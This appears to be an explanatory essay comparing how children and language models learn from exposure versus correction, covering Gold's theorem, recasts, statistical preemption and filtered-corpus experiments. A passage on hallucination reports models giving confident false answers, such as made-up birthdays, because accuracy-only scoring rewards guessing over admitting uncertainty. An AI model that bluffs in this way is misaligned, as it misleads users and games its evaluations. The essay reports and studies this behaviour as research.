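# How much explicit correction shapes learned behaviour compared with exposure to data

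## What counts as correction, and what counts as exposure?

A learner can acquire a behaviour through exposure or correction. Exposure consists of examples, such as the speech a child hears or the human-written text used to train a language model (a program that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is). Correction is a response indicating that something the learner did was wrong. Linguists have argued since the 1960s over how much correction children get and whether they need any. The same question now comes up for language models, which get most of their behaviour from huge collections of text. Developers then adjust the models with far less data, only some of it corrective.

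Young English-speaking children often say "mouses". This error is called overregularisation because the child applies a regular rule, adding -s, to a word that is an exception. A child is exposed to the right form when, for example, a parent reads aloud a story about some mice. In *Of Mouses and Mans*, Waller, Yurovsky and Nozari (2024) give two examples of correction. A parent might answer "No! You say mice", or might say "Yes, those are mice!", which accepts what the child meant and changes the word without pointing out the error.

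The model error comes from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). They asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, as his birthday is in autumn. Exposure here would mean text that states the date, or sample conversations in which the reply to such a question is "I don't know". Correction would mean a low score for "3 July", or a comparison that marks "I don't know" as the better of two replies. Confident errors persist in newer systems. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Its report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), found many reliable answers but also outdated information presented as current.

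### Positive and negative evidence

Positive evidence consists of examples of acceptable behaviour, such as well-formed sentences or demonstration answers. Direct negative evidence is an explicit or implicit signal that something the learner produced was wrong. Indirect negative evidence is what a learner infers from the absence of forms it expected to encounter.

The last of these is the least intuitive, and *Error and expectation in language learning* (Ramscar, Dye and McCauley, 2013) explains it with an experiment that Robert Rescorla published in 1968. Rats heard tones followed by mild shocks, and learned to freeze at the tone. A second group got the same number of pairings of tone and shock, plus extra tones with no shock after them. The more extra tones the rats heard, the less they froze. Nobody had corrected them, but their expectation weakened because shocks they expected did not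 come. On this account, a child who half expects "mouses" whenever several mice are in view, and hears "mice" every time, is getting evidence against "mouses" even though no adult comments on it.

So exposure carries some negative evidence, and how much depends on where the examples come from. If "mouses" is missing from thousands of ordinary conversations, that is some evidence against the word, because the speakers had plenty of occasions to say it. Its absence from a hand-picked list of sentences may reflect only how they were picked. On this point, *Differential Use of Implicit Negative Evidence in Generative and Discriminative Language Learning* contrasts older learnability arguments, which hold that children need innate knowledge to make up for missing correction, with later statistical models, which learn complex rules from positive examples alone. The two make different assumptions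 about the distribution that generates the input.

Direct negative evidence comes in several forms, which research on language teaching has classified most carefully. *The role of learner engagement with corrective feedback in EFL/ESL classrooms* classifies feedback by whether it provides the correct form or pushes the learner to produce it, and by whether it is explicit or implicit. "No! You say mice" is explicit correction that provides the form. A recast (or reformulation) repeats the learner's utterance with the error corrected, without saying that there was an error, as in "Yes, those are mice!" A prompt signals an error but withholds the correct form, so that the learner must find it. This sense of "prompt" is unrelated to the text a user types into a chatbot. *The Relationships among Chinese University EFL Learners' Feedback-Seeking Behavior* lists the usual kinds of prompt: elicitation,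 hints about the rule, requests for clarification, and repetition of what the learner said.

Recasts are hard to classify. They offer both negative feedback and positive input, as *The impact of single versus multiple recasts* notes, and scholars disagree about whether the feedback counts as negative evidence. In *A multiple process solution to the logical problem of language acquisition*, MacWhinney (2004) discusses a child who says "Nobody don't like me" and a mother who replies "Nobody likes you? Sure they do." He argues that this can't simply be called negative evidence, since the mother corrects the child by giving a correct example. Waller and colleagues do call recasts implicit negative evidence, and their counts give some support. In recorded family conversations, caregivers changed the child's plural after 50 of 197 overregularised utterances and after only 3 of 2,221 correct ones.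 A recast is therefore a fairly reliable sign of an error for any child who notices it. But it still mixes correction with exposure, because a child who says "mice" after a recast may have registered the contrast with "mouses" or may simply have heard the word.

### What each stage of training supplies

A large language model is first pretrained on a large corpus. For each passage, the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the training program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next more probable. According to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper by Kalai and colleagues, the model at this stage "sees only positive examples of fluent language", with no labels for true and false. But pretraining still provides indirect negative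 evidence. Because the probabilities must sum to one, raising the probability of "mice" lowers the probability of alternatives such as "mouses".

A large corpus also contains grammar guides, and forum threads in which one person tells another that "mouses" is wrong. These passages contain information about errors, but the model learns to predict them like any other text, and none of them is a response to the model's own output.

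Midtraining is a final, smaller stage of next-token training on selected data, such as textbooks, code or documents in a particular style. The evidence is still positive, because developers change which examples the model is trained on and when, but not the kind of training signal.

Everything after that is post-training, which developers do in several ways. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they write or collect demonstration answers and train the model to predict them token by token, much as in pretraining. In preference training, best known in the form of direct preference optimisation (DPO), they take two answers to the same question, one marked as better, and raise the probability of the better answer relative to the other. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates answers, a scoring procedure grades them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones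 less likely. The grade may come from a program that checks a calculation, or from a reward model, a second network trained to predict people's preferences.

Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, draw the line within post-training, because pretraining and SFT supply only positive examples and negative ones first enter with preference data, through either DPO or RL from human feedback. By this distinction, SFT is exposure to a small set of chosen examples. This holds even when a developer corrects a bad answer from the model and trains on the corrected version, because the bad answer plays no part in the update. The update is the same as if the good answer had come from a textbook. Comparing fine-tuning with pretraining is therefore different from comparing correction with exposure. An experiment in which a behaviour learned through SFT fades under further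 training is evidence about a small set of examples seen late in training, and doesn't show whether correction fades.

A DPO pair is direct negative evidence in the strict sense only when the model itself wrote the rejected answer. That answer may instead come from a different model or a person, and then the pair concerns an error the learner never made, as when a child overhears a parent correcting a sibling. When the rejected answer is the model's own, the pair is close to a recast, with the wrong form and the right form side by side, except that the pair also states which is which. RL always works on the model's own output, but a good part of its signal is approval. A low score is more like a prompt in the classroom sense, because it withholds the right answer and does not locate the mistake. *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?* (Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi,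 2026) reports that caregivers' everyday reactions do not locate the mistake either. A parent's "what?" applies to the whole utterance, and may be about a mispronounced word.

Which behaviour a score corrects also depends on the scoring rule. Kalai and colleagues point out that most tests of language models award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, making up a birthday never scores lower than abstaining and occasionally scores higher. On a factual quiz, OpenAI reports that its older model o4-mini answered 24% of questions correctly and 75% wrongly, while the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly and declined the rest. The older model scores higher on accuracy alone. If developers optimise a model for such tests, it gets plenty of feedback but none that discourages bluffing, so OpenAI proposes penalising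 a confident error more heavily than an admission of uncertainty.

### Kind, amount and timing

Comparisons of correction with exposure usually let the kind of signal, its amount and its timing all vary at once. Waller and colleagues use a thought experiment to show how hard these are to separate. A talkative child says things like "mouses" all day, while a taciturn one avoids any plural she is unsure of. Both hear adults say "mice", but only the talkative child ever hears it as feedback on an error. If the talkative child learns faster, correction may be the reason. But the errors may also have led adults to say "mice" more often, in which case the advantage comes from hearing the word more. To rule this out, the researchers ran experiments in which every child heard the correct forms equally often, either before or after trying the word.

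With models, researchers can set the quantities directly. Hamdan and Yuret trained two separate add-ons for Mistral-7B, a fairly small open model, on school science questions, one with correct answers and one with incorrect ones. On a multiple-choice test, they scored each option by its log-probability under the first add-on minus its log-probability under the second. Doubling the number of correct answers raised accuracy by less than one percentage point on average, while going from 64 to 128 incorrect answers raised it by nearly 15 points.

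That is a striking difference between kinds of example at similar amounts, but all of these examples came after pretraining. Hamdan and Yuret think that a few hundred wrong answers cannot have taught the model much science, and that the knowledge must have been there already. The result doesn't show what wrong answers would do for a model with little prior exposure to data. The wrong answers were also other options from the test, so nobody was correcting the model's own mistakes.

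Amount is also hard to measure because it depends on the unit chosen. A thousand-word demonstration and a single score on a thousand-word answer each count as one example, yet the demonstration supplies a target at every token. For children, too, the count depends on what one treats as feedback. *Children Change Their Answers in Response to Neutral Follow‐Up Questions* reports that in CHILDES, a large database of recorded conversations with children, words such as "right" and "yes" outnumber "wrong" and "no" by roughly 20 to 1. This ratio is little guide to how often parents correct grammar, since a parent's "no" is more often about behaviour, and it doesn't show how often the children deserved a "yes".

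Timing covers both the stage of learning and the delay between an utterance and the response to it. The same kind of exposure can help at one stage and set learners back at another. Ramscar and colleagues gave children a memory task with items whose names have regular plurals. Afterwards, six-year-olds made fewer errors such as "mouses", while four-year-olds made more.

Liu and colleagues separate correction from exposure more cleanly than most. They pretrained small models on 100,000, 1 million or 10 million words of speech addressed to children, leaving out what the children said, and then applied RL with rewards modelled on different caregiver reactions. Each type of reward therefore followed the same exposure. However, the models received rewards only after pretraining, whereas a child gets both exposure and feedback from the start.

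The table sets out the usual combinations. The amounts for the training stages are rough orders of magnitude for large models.

| Source | Kind of signal | Amount | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Positive; indirect negative | Trillions of tokens | First |
| SFT | Positive, from chosen answers | Thousands to millions of demonstrations | After pretraining, usually early in post-training |
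| DPO | Positive and negative, in labelled pairs | Thousands to millions of pairs | Usually after SFT |
| RL | Scores on the model's own answers, high and low | Varies widely; often one score per answer | Usually late, after each answer |
| Child-directed speech | Positive; indirect negative | Millions of words a year | From birth, alongside the child's own speech |
| Recasts | Positive and implicit direct negative | About a quarter of errors like "mouses" | Immediately after the error, while the child is still learning |

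### Where child and model differ

A child hears perhaps tens of millions of words before starting school, a tiny fraction of what a large model processes in pretraining. After that much text, a model has no difficulty with "mice", and its remaining errors concern things that are rare even in trillions of tokens. Kalai and colleagues show that if a fifth of the birthdays in a corpus appear there exactly once, we should expect a pretrained model to give false dates for at least a fifth of them. "Mouses" follows a pattern found in other plurals, whereas a model cannot work out Kalai's birthday from other people's. Correction can therefore move a child from "mouses" to a form she has already heard many times, but a low score for "3 July" does not reveal the true date, so at best it can teach the model to abstain.

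Learners also differ in their goals. Waller and colleagues observe that learners in a lesson are there to learn the words and can be expected to process the feedback fully. At home, language accompanies some other activity, and a child may pay no attention to a correction. MacWhinney also gives an explicit version of the "Nobody don't like me" exchange, in which the mother repeatedly supplies "Nobody likes me" and the child, after eight rounds, says "Nobody don't likes me". She was very likely thinking about something other than verb agreement. A model in training has no competing activity, and the training procedure computes an update from every demonstration or score it receives. Inattention may therefore explain why a child fails to learn from a correction, but it has no close counterpart in a model.

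Finally, children and models receive feedback through different channels. A recast comes in the middle of a conversation, accompanied by tone of voice, gaze and gesture, and the child must work out immediately what it was about. What the child learns from it can last. For a model, conversation and learning are normally separate. If a user tells a chatbot that Kalai was not born in July, the next reply may well be better, but the model's weights don't change unless a developer later uses the transcript for training, as a score, a preference pair or a demonstration. If the developer keeps only the improved reply as a demonstration, the model receives the user's correction as exposure.

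## Can a learner get the right rules without being corrected?

A child who hears "he's tall" and "Mary's coming" every day might conclude that "is" can always be shortened to "'s". English doesn't allow "He is taller than she's", but she will never hear anything that contradicts her rule, because every contraction adults produce fits it. *Language learning from positive evidence, reconsidered* (Hsu, Chater and Vitányi, 2013) uses this example to explain what linguists call the logical problem of language acquisition. A learner whose rule is too narrow will eventually hear a sentence that it excludes and can then widen it, but the sentences she hears won't reveal that a rule is too broad. A puzzled look when she says "John isn't coming but Mary's" would be direct negative evidence, which the argument assumes children get too little of or ignore.

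"Mouses" raises the same difficulty. A child who says both "mouses" and "mice" has all the forms adults use, plus an extra one, so hearing "mice" again doesn't rule out "mouses". Yet children do stop saying "mouses", and if correction isn't the reason, something else must narrow the rule. Many linguists concluded that children are born with knowledge that does this, so a question about feedback became one about innateness.

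### Gold's theorem

E. Mark Gold gave the problem a mathematical form in *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967). The psycholinguist Levelt recalls that linguists and psycholinguists ignored the paper at first. Its theorem later became the best-known result on whether languages are learnable. *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) clearly explains the theorem and the many ways people have misread it.

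In Gold's model, a language is a set of sentences. The learner receives sentences one at a time and after each one guesses which language in a fixed class they come from. It identifies the language in the limit if it eventually reaches the right guess and never changes it. There is no deadline, and the learner need not know that it has finished. Gold compared two sources of data. A text contains every sentence of the language at least once, in any order, and nothing else. An informant also supplies ungrammatical strings, and labels each string as in or out of the language. A class of languages is identifiable from text if a single learner succeeds on every language in the class, whatever text it gets.

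The sentences "It is good", "It is very good", "It is very very good" and so on show why text can fail. For each number there is a finite language that allows up to that many "verys", and there is one infinite language with no limit. An adversary who knows how the learner works could repeat "It is good" until the learner guesses the language with no "very". The adversary could then add "It is very good" and alternate the two sentences until the learner guesses the language that allows up to one "very", and so on.

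If the learner gets stuck at some stage, the adversary never moves on, and the learner has failed on a finite language. This includes the case where the learner guesses the infinite language early, since every later sentence will be consistent with that guess. If the learner never gets stuck, the adversary's sequence contains every sentence of the infinite language, so it is a text for that language. The learner then changes its guess infinitely often and never settles on the right one.

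Any class that contains all finite languages and at least one infinite language contains a ladder like this, so no learner can identify it from text. The standard classes in formal grammar, such as the context-free languages, all meet this condition. A better memory or strategy would not help, because the proof covers every possible way of turning a sample into a guess.

With an informant, the problem in this example becomes easy. The learner guesses that there is no limit on the number of "verys" until the informant labels a sentence with, say, six of them as ungrammatical. Gold proved that a learner with an informant can identify any language in a very large class, the primitive recursive languages, which includes all the context-free and context-sensitive ones.

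Gold's informant gives the learner more information than the text does, as well as a different kind. *Gold's theorems and the logical problem of language acquisition* (Scholz, 2004) points out that the informant eventually supplies all the facts about what is not in the language, and that no child gets anything close to that. A parent who now and then says "you say mice" is not an informant in this sense, so the theorem doesn't prove that language learners need correction, or measure how much occasional correction helps.

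Gold offered three possible explanations for how children learn languages despite his result. The class of possible human languages may be much smaller than the formal classes suggest, so that it contains no ladder. Children may receive negative evidence "in a way we do not recognize" (quoted by Ramscar and colleagues). Or the texts that children encounter may be restricted so that a child can treat the absence of a string from a certain context as evidence against it. Most later replies develop one of these ideas.

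Some accounts, including MacWhinney's, mistakenly say that Gold ruled out negative evidence because of Brown and Hanlon's findings on how parents respond to ungrammatical speech. Their study appeared in 1970, three years after Gold's paper. Gold relied on the general opinion of child language researchers in the mid-1960s.

### Innate constraints

The first solution appealed most to linguists who already believed in innate grammar. Clark and Lappin (2011) quote Kenneth Wexler, who wrote in 1999 that without serious constraints on human grammar "no possible learning mechanism" could learn the class of human grammars. On this view, the constraints must exist because children do learn these grammars, and the constraints must be innate because children need them so early.

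Clark and Lappin reply that Gold's results do not entail this, and Johnson explains that the argument uses "learnable" in two senses. In Gold's sense, a learner has unlimited time but must succeed on every text, including the adversary's. In the everyday sense, a normal child in a normal home acquires roughly the language of the people around her by about the age of five. Johnson cites an estimate that this takes about 4.3 million sentences. Gold's theorem concerns the first sense, while the observation that children succeed concerns the second. An adversarial text that defeats every learner may well exist for human languages too, but children do not hear such a text from their families.

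The theorem also doesn't specify what kind of constraint would help. The difficulty comes from how the candidate languages nest inside each other, not from how many there are. A learner can easily identify a language from an infinite class in which no two languages share a sentence, because the first sentence settles it. Dana Angluin proved in 1980 that, roughly, text is enough when each language in the class has a finite sample of sentences that isn't wholly contained in any smaller language nested inside it. Once a learner has seen that sample, it can guess the language without risk of guessing too broadly. Limits on memory or general habits of thought might shape the class in this way, just as a specifically linguistic endowment could.

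A more practical objection is that some restrictions apply to single words in a single language, as Boyd and Goldberg (2011) observe in *Learning What NOT to Say*. In English a magician can make a woman vanish but can't "vanish the woman", and one can tell someone the news but not "explain him the news". A child born with a category for verbs that behave like "explain" would still have to learn, without being told, that "explain" belongs in it. She would also have to learn that the plural of "mouse" is "mice". Innate knowledge could include a general principle that each meaning has one form, as Steven Pinker proposed, and then hearing "mice" would count against "mouses". But exposure would still supply the facts about individual words, and the innate part would be a rule for drawing conclusions from them.

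### Competition between forms

MacWhinney takes up this idea but doesn't treat the principle as absolute or innate. In his Competition Model, "goed" and "went" compete whenever a child wants to express the past of "go". Analogy with "jumped" and "played" supports "goed". Memory of what other people say supports "went", weakly at first and then more strongly each time the child hears it. Eventually "went" wins consistently, and the child stops saying "goed" without having to learn that it is wrong.

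Competition is one of seven solutions that MacWhinney offers, and he thinks they work together. Two are formal. Linguists can describe human languages with more restricted grammars that are learnable from text, or they can relax Gold's requirement of perfect, permanent success. The other four concern what children do. Children often use a verb only in patterns they have heard it in. They form finer categories when a broad one leads to errors. They monitor their own speech, as in "I gived, uh, gave my friend a peach", and they can notice that expected forms never occur.

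Scholz objects that conservatism doesn't escape Gold's theorem, because every strategy fails in one of two ways. She illustrates them with two imaginary learners, Bold Bonnie and Cautious Connie. Bonnie sometimes guesses an infinite language, and if the target turns out to be finite, nothing she hears will show her she is wrong. Connie never guesses an infinite language while a finite one fits the data, so if the target is infinite, she keeps guessing larger finite languages forever.

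This is right about the theorem, but a child who has to stop saying "goed" is not facing Gold's adversary. She needs to hear "went" often enough, and normal conversation ensures that. Johnson similarly notes that a learner who retreats from a broad rule because certain sentences never appear can solve the informal logical problem but still falls under Gold's theorem, which covers all learners. So a mechanism can explain how a real child recovers even if it doesn't get around the theorem.

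Competition works best where the right and wrong forms mean the same thing, as "went" and "goed" do. For "unsqueeze", an error that Melissa Bowerman raised as a difficulty, MacWhinney has to suggest "release" or "let go" as the competitor, which is less convincing.

### What probability adds

In Gold's texts, sentences have no probabilities. Each sentence must appear at least once, but it can appear with any frequency. Sentences in people's speech do have probabilities, so a broad rule can lose support even if the learner never hears a counterexample.

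If a narrow grammar allows 50 equally likely sentences and a broad one allows 100 equally likely sentences, including those 50, each shared sentence has probability 1/50 under the narrow grammar and 1/100 under the broad one. After a learner hears ten independent sentences that fit both grammars, the evidence favours the narrow one by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, to 1. Psychologists call this the size principle. A learner who began with no preference should now be 99.9% sure of the narrow grammar. One who began by thinking the broad grammar a thousand times more likely would be about evenly split, and would need another ten such sentences to reach 99.9%.

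The calculation depends on how the sentences reached the learner. If a father says the same sentence ten times because his daughter keeps asking for it, the repetitions are not independent evidence, and the ratio may be little better than 2 to 1. If a teacher picks sentences because they fit both grammars, those sentences don't favour either grammar. The size principle therefore doesn't help against Gold's adversary, who chooses every sentence with the learner in mind.

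James Horning applied probability to grammar learning in 1969, two years after Gold. According to MacWhinney, Horning required a high probability of identifying the grammar instead of a guarantee of never making another error, and showed that positive evidence is then enough. MacWhinney finds it surprising that the result got so little attention. Scholz, who is otherwise critical of MacWhinney, agrees that such probabilistic work falls entirely outside Gold's assumptions.

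Hsu and colleagues develop the idea with a learner that prefers the simplest grammar, meaning the one that gives the shortest total description of what the learner has heard. That description includes both the grammar and the sentences encoded using it. A sentence with probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits to encode, so a grammar that makes the observed sentences more probable shortens their encoding. An extra restriction makes the grammar longer, so it is worth adding only if it shortens the encoded sentences by more than it lengthens the grammar.

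Invented numbers for the contraction rule show how this works. Suppose the restriction against "taller than she's" takes 50 bits to state. If the broad rule predicts a contraction in half of such contexts, the restricted grammar saves one bit each time the child hears the full form "taller than she is", so the savings match the length of the restriction after 50 occurrences. If the broad rule predicts a contraction only once in a hundred times, each occurrence saves about 0.0145 bits, and the child needs about 3,450 of them. The wrong form is absent in both cases, but its absence is stronger evidence when the broad rule predicts it more often.

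In *‘Ideal learning’ of natural language*, Chater and Vitányi proved a limit on how much an ideal version of this learner overgeneralises. At each word, the learner gives some probability to ungrammatical continuations. The expected sum of these probabilities over an endless corpus is at most K/ln 2, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the language with the right probabilities. Because this sum is finite, the expected error must shrink towards zero, even if no one points out the learner's mistakes. The learner also doesn't need to know in advance what kind of grammar it is looking for.

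The theorem shows that learning without correction is logically possible, but it is a poor guide to how children learn. K covers everything that shapes what people say, so it may be very large. If it were a million bits, the bound would allow about 1.44 million words' worth of error. A child who had heard 20 million words could give 7% of her predictions to ungrammatical continuations and still be within that bound. The ideal learner is also uncomputable, so no brain or machine can do exactly what it does. Finally, the result assumes that adults never make grammatical slips.

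Hsu and Chater estimated how much input a simplicity-based learner would need to learn particular restrictions in English, using large collections of adult speech and writing as a stand-in for what people hear. The estimates ranged from a few months' worth of input to more than a lifetime's. In a follow-up, Hsu, Chater and Vitányi asked 200 native speakers to judge 15 constructions. The more learnable a restriction was by these estimates, the more clearly speakers preferred the grammatical version to the ungrammatical one, with a correlation of 0.67.

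That is decent evidence that the amount of exposure matters. Correction could also play a role, because children have more chances to break a restriction that comes up often and get a response. Some restrictions would take more than a lifetime to learn by this kind of counting, so speakers who respect them must be relying on something more, perhaps similarity to restrictions they already know.

### Learning from failed expectations

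Ramscar and colleagues propose a learning rule simple enough for four-year-olds and rats. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published it in 1972 for animal conditioning. Each cue has a strength that measures how far it predicts an outcome. After each event, the strength of every cue present changes by a learning rate times the difference between what happened (1 if the outcome occurred, 0 if it didn't) and what those cues together predicted. If the cues together predict "mice" with a strength of 0.6 and the learning rate is 0.1, hearing "mice" raises each cue's strength by 0.04, and not hearing it lowers each cue's strength by 0.06.

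When a child sees several mice and hears "mice", at least four cues are present: stuff in view, several items, a mousy look, and several mice. All four occur with "mice" equally often, so positive evidence alone can't separate them. But the child also sees several cups, or a single mouse, without hearing "mice". When the general cues lead the child to expect the word and it isn't said, those cues weaken, leaving "several mice" as the strongest cue.

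The same model explains where "mouses" comes from. Children usually hear a word ending in -s when they see several of something, so early on the cue "several items" pushes them towards adding -s to "mouse". This effect fades as general cues lose strength. In one simulation with 28 regular nouns and another with nouns from real speech to American children, the model produced some correct forms, then went through a period of errors, then produced correct forms consistently, much as children do.

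The model also predicts that practice with regular plurals such as "rats" should make "mouses" more likely early in learning and less likely later. Early on, practice mainly strengthens the -s ending. Later, the ending can't get much stronger, and practice mainly weakens the general cues that lead to the error.

The memory task mentioned earlier tested this prediction with 38 four-year-olds and 40 six-year-olds. The children first named pictures for a Cookie Monster puppet, including six items with irregular plurals such as mice, geese and feet. The puppet was encouraging whatever the child said. Half of the children then saw new pictures of rats, dolls, ducks and other things with regular plurals, and answered "yes" or "no" when asked whether Cookie Monster had seen things with that name before, so they didn't have to say any plurals. The other half did a similar task with colours. Then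 everyone named the original pictures again.

After the task with regular plurals, overregularised answers fell from 2.25 out of six to 1.5 among six-year-olds, while they rose from 2.54 to 3.27 among four-year-olds. Neither age group changed much after the colour task. The evidence for the younger group is weaker than the paper suggests, because the reported test statistic corresponds to a one-tailed p-value of about 0.05, not the printed 0.02. A second way of scoring the same answers gives a clearer result.

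The six-year-olds improved on "mice" without hearing the word during training and without anyone correcting them. If anything, the puppet had approved of their errors.

Ramscar and colleagues conclude that there "simply is no logical problem" in how children who say "mouses" come to say "mice". That seems fair for plurals. But the second test came straight after the training, so the experiment doesn't show whether the improvement lasted. It also had no group of children who were corrected instead. Plurals are also a favourable case for learning without correction, because children keep hearing the right word in exactly the situations where they expect the wrong one.

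### Forms too rare to miss

Absence is much less informative when the learner had no reason to expect the form. Scholz gives the example of a learner who has never heard "wombat" and "soliloquy" in the same clause. She would be wrong to conclude that grammar forbids the combination, and a learner who always reasoned this way would adopt endless false restrictions.

One solution is to compare how often a form occurs with how often it would be expected to occur by chance. Boyd and Goldberg describe a calculation by Anatol Stefanowitsch for sentences such as "Dad said Sue something nice". In his corpus of 136,551 verbs, "say" occurs 3,333 times and the double-object pattern (as in "told Sue something") occurs 1,824 times. If verbs and patterns combined freely, "say" should appear in the pattern about 1,824 × 3,333 / 136,551 times, or 44.5. It never does, which is unlikely to be chance. But for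 a verb that occurs only ten times in the corpus, the expected number is 0.13, so a count of zero is likely whether or not the combination is grammatical.

Boyd and Goldberg point out that the method also goes wrong for common verbs. "Cough" and "snore" are frequent and almost never take an object, so a learner who relied on counts would reject "The python coughed her back out" and "snoring his head off", even though both are fine.

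They argue instead for statistical preemption, in which the learner notices that people consistently use a different form where the expected one would have suited. If adults keep saying "explained the news to him" in contexts that would favour "explained him the news", the second form is probably not available. The same reasoning doesn't rule out "the python coughed", because "the person coughed" is not another way of saying it. Patricia Brooks and Michael Tomasello tested the idea in 1999 with invented verbs. Six- and seven-year-olds who heard both "The cow is chamming" and "Ernie's making the cow cham" were less than half as likely to say "Ernie chammed the cow" as children who had heard only the first pattern. The "making" sentence had given them another way to express the same thing. On this view, a recast is a special case of preemption in which the alternative comes immediately after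 the child's error.

Preemption still needs examples, and there may be none for rare words. In that case, learners seem to generalize from similar words. English speakers avoid "the asleep boy" though they accept "the sleepy boy", and Boyd and Goldberg found in experiments that speakers tentatively extend this restriction to unfamiliar adjectives of the same type. They also found that speakers don't treat an alternative phrasing as evidence of a restriction when the context gives another reason for using it.

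A learner who assumes that unheard forms are forbidden can make the opposite mistake and reject a form that is grammatical but rare. Noam Chomsky argued that children must know innately how to form questions such as "Is the man who is running coming?", because they may never hear one. MacWhinney searched about 3 million utterances in recordings of speech to children and found only one question of this type. The learner has to use related forms to work out whether a missing form is forbidden or just rare. The same recordings contain hundreds of questions such as "Where is the dog that you like?", from which a child could learn that the verb at the front belongs to the main clause.

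### What language models add

For decades these arguments concerned idealised learners or small simulations. Language models now learn most of a grammar from text, and researchers can inspect or change everything the models learn from. Models that have only been pretrained are the most useful for testing these arguments, because developers have not yet given any feedback on their answers.

GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, was trained without labelled errors. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2020) tested it on 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, where the two sentences in each pair differ in one grammatical point and only one is acceptable. GPT-2 gave the acceptable sentence the higher probability in about 82% of pairs, compared with 89% agreement for individual human judges.

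A model can get a high average score without having learned the exceptions to a rule. In *Language Models Can Learn Exceptions to Syntactic Rules*, Leong and Linzen (2023) studied verbs that resist the passive, such as "last". "The vacation lasted five days" is fine, but "Five days was lasted by the vacation" is not, although most verbs with an object-like phrase can be made passive. GPT-2's probabilities closely matched people's judgements of which verbs resist it. Verbs that were rarer in the passive tended to sound worse in it, but some sounded much worse than their frequency would predict.

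To find out what causes such a preference, researchers remove or alter certain sentences in a corpus and train new models on the result. Leong and Linzen did this for the passive in a 2024 follow-up, *Testing learning hypotheses using neural networks by manipulating learning data*. Changing how often a verb appeared in the passive changed how readily the model accepted it there, but changing the evidence about the verb's meaning had no significant effect. The model therefore learned the exception at least partly from the distribution of positive examples.

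Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, asked how models learn a pattern that is rare but allowed, as in "a beautiful five days". They removed every sentence with this pattern from a corpus of about 100 million words and trained a model on the rest. It still learned the pattern better than it learned versions with the words in the wrong order. Further removals suggested that the model was generalising from related phrases such as "a few days". Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024) found much the same for a wide range of constructions in *Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models can Generalize from Indirect Evidence*. These models did not treat a pattern's absence from the data as a sign that it was forbidden, and a learner must avoid the same mistake with Chomsky's questions.

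The results count against the claim that no learner could acquire such rules from positive examples without a built-in grammar, but they don't show that children learn in the same way. GPT-2 learned from far more words than a child hears. The filtered-corpus studies can use amounts closer to human experience, but their models usually go over the same text several times. Models also compute a prediction for every token and adjust to every error. MacWhinney objected to earlier neural networks on this ground. He argued that a child would have to check her expectations against other people's speech almost continuously to learn at the same rate, and he doubted that children do. But a child also has advantages over a text-only model, because she can see what people are talking about and usually has some idea of what they are trying to say.

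Filtered-corpus studies also vary only the exposure. They can show that a model learns a restriction without correction, and how much worse it does when certain examples are missing, but they don't compare it with models that receive feedback on their own errors. A model that can learn a rule from a hundred million words of text might need far fewer if it were also corrected.

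## Are children corrected, and does it change how they speak?

Parental correction may make no difference to a child's grammar for several reasons. A parent might never respond to "mouses", or might respond to "mouses" and "mice" in the same way, so that the reply carries no information about the error. If the replies do differ, the child may not notice. A child who notices and learns something might have learned it just as well without any correction. Researchers have often treated evidence about one of these points as if it settled the others.

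### Approval and disapproval

The psychologist B. F. Skinner proposed in 1957 that adults teach children to talk by rewarding rough attempts at first and later insisting on closer ones. Noam Chomsky replied in 1959 that he could find no support for this. In 1970 Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon tested the idea on recordings of three American children, known as Adam, Eve and Sarah, talking with adults at home. They found no link between whether a child's sentence was grammatical and whether the parent expressed approval or disapproval. Parents also seemed to understand ungrammatical sentences about as well as grammatical ones, so the children did not need better grammar to get their message across.

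Parents mostly approved of what their children said when it was true. *Negative Evidence on Negative Evidence* (Morgan, Bonamo and Travis, 1995), which looks again at the same three children, gives an example in which an adult answered the ungrammatical "Mama isn't boy, he a girl" with "That's right."

Brown and Hanlon studied three families and one kind of feedback, but their result came to support a much broader claim. Ramscar and Yarlett (2007) describe how it is used to support a premise of the logical problem of language acquisition, that children do not get the feedback they would need. Morgan and colleagues doubted that correction does much, yet even they call the evidence that children get none "rather slim". Apart from Brown and Hanlon's study, they found little more than a few anecdotes.

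### Replies that differ after errors

In 1984, Kathy Hirsh-Pasek, Rebecca Treiman and Maita Schneiderman confirmed that parents' explicit approval does not depend on grammar. They also looked at how often parents repeated what the child had said, with or without changes, and found that parents repeated ungrammatical sentences more often than grammatical ones. Parents of the youngest children in the study repeated 21% of their children's ungrammatical sentences.

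Other researchers then counted more kinds of reply as possible feedback, including repetitions and clarification questions in *Feedback to first language learners* (Demetras, Post and Snow, 1986). By 1989, five studies had found the same general pattern in replies to young children. An ungrammatical sentence such as "See ball" was more likely to get an expanded reply such as "See the ball", while a grammatical one was more likely to get an exact repetition or a reply that moved the conversation on.

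The rates are hard to compare because each team defined its categories differently. Hirsh-Pasek's 21% includes exact repetitions, which don't correct the error, as when an adult answers "I don't got nose bleed" with the same words. John Bohannon and Laura Stanowicz used a narrower category in 1988 and found that adults recast 15% of ungrammatical utterances.

Chouinard and Clark (2003), in *Adult reformulations of child errors as negative evidence*, explain that parents recast children's errors because they often need to check what a small child means. Parents may break off to ask, or work the corrected version into their next remark, and either way the child hears the conventional form for what she was trying to say. The study followed five children aged two to four, three learning English and two learning French. Adults reformulated errors significantly more often than they repeated error-free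 utterances. The rate was similar for errors of pronunciation, word form, word choice and sentence structure, and higher with younger children, who also made more errors.

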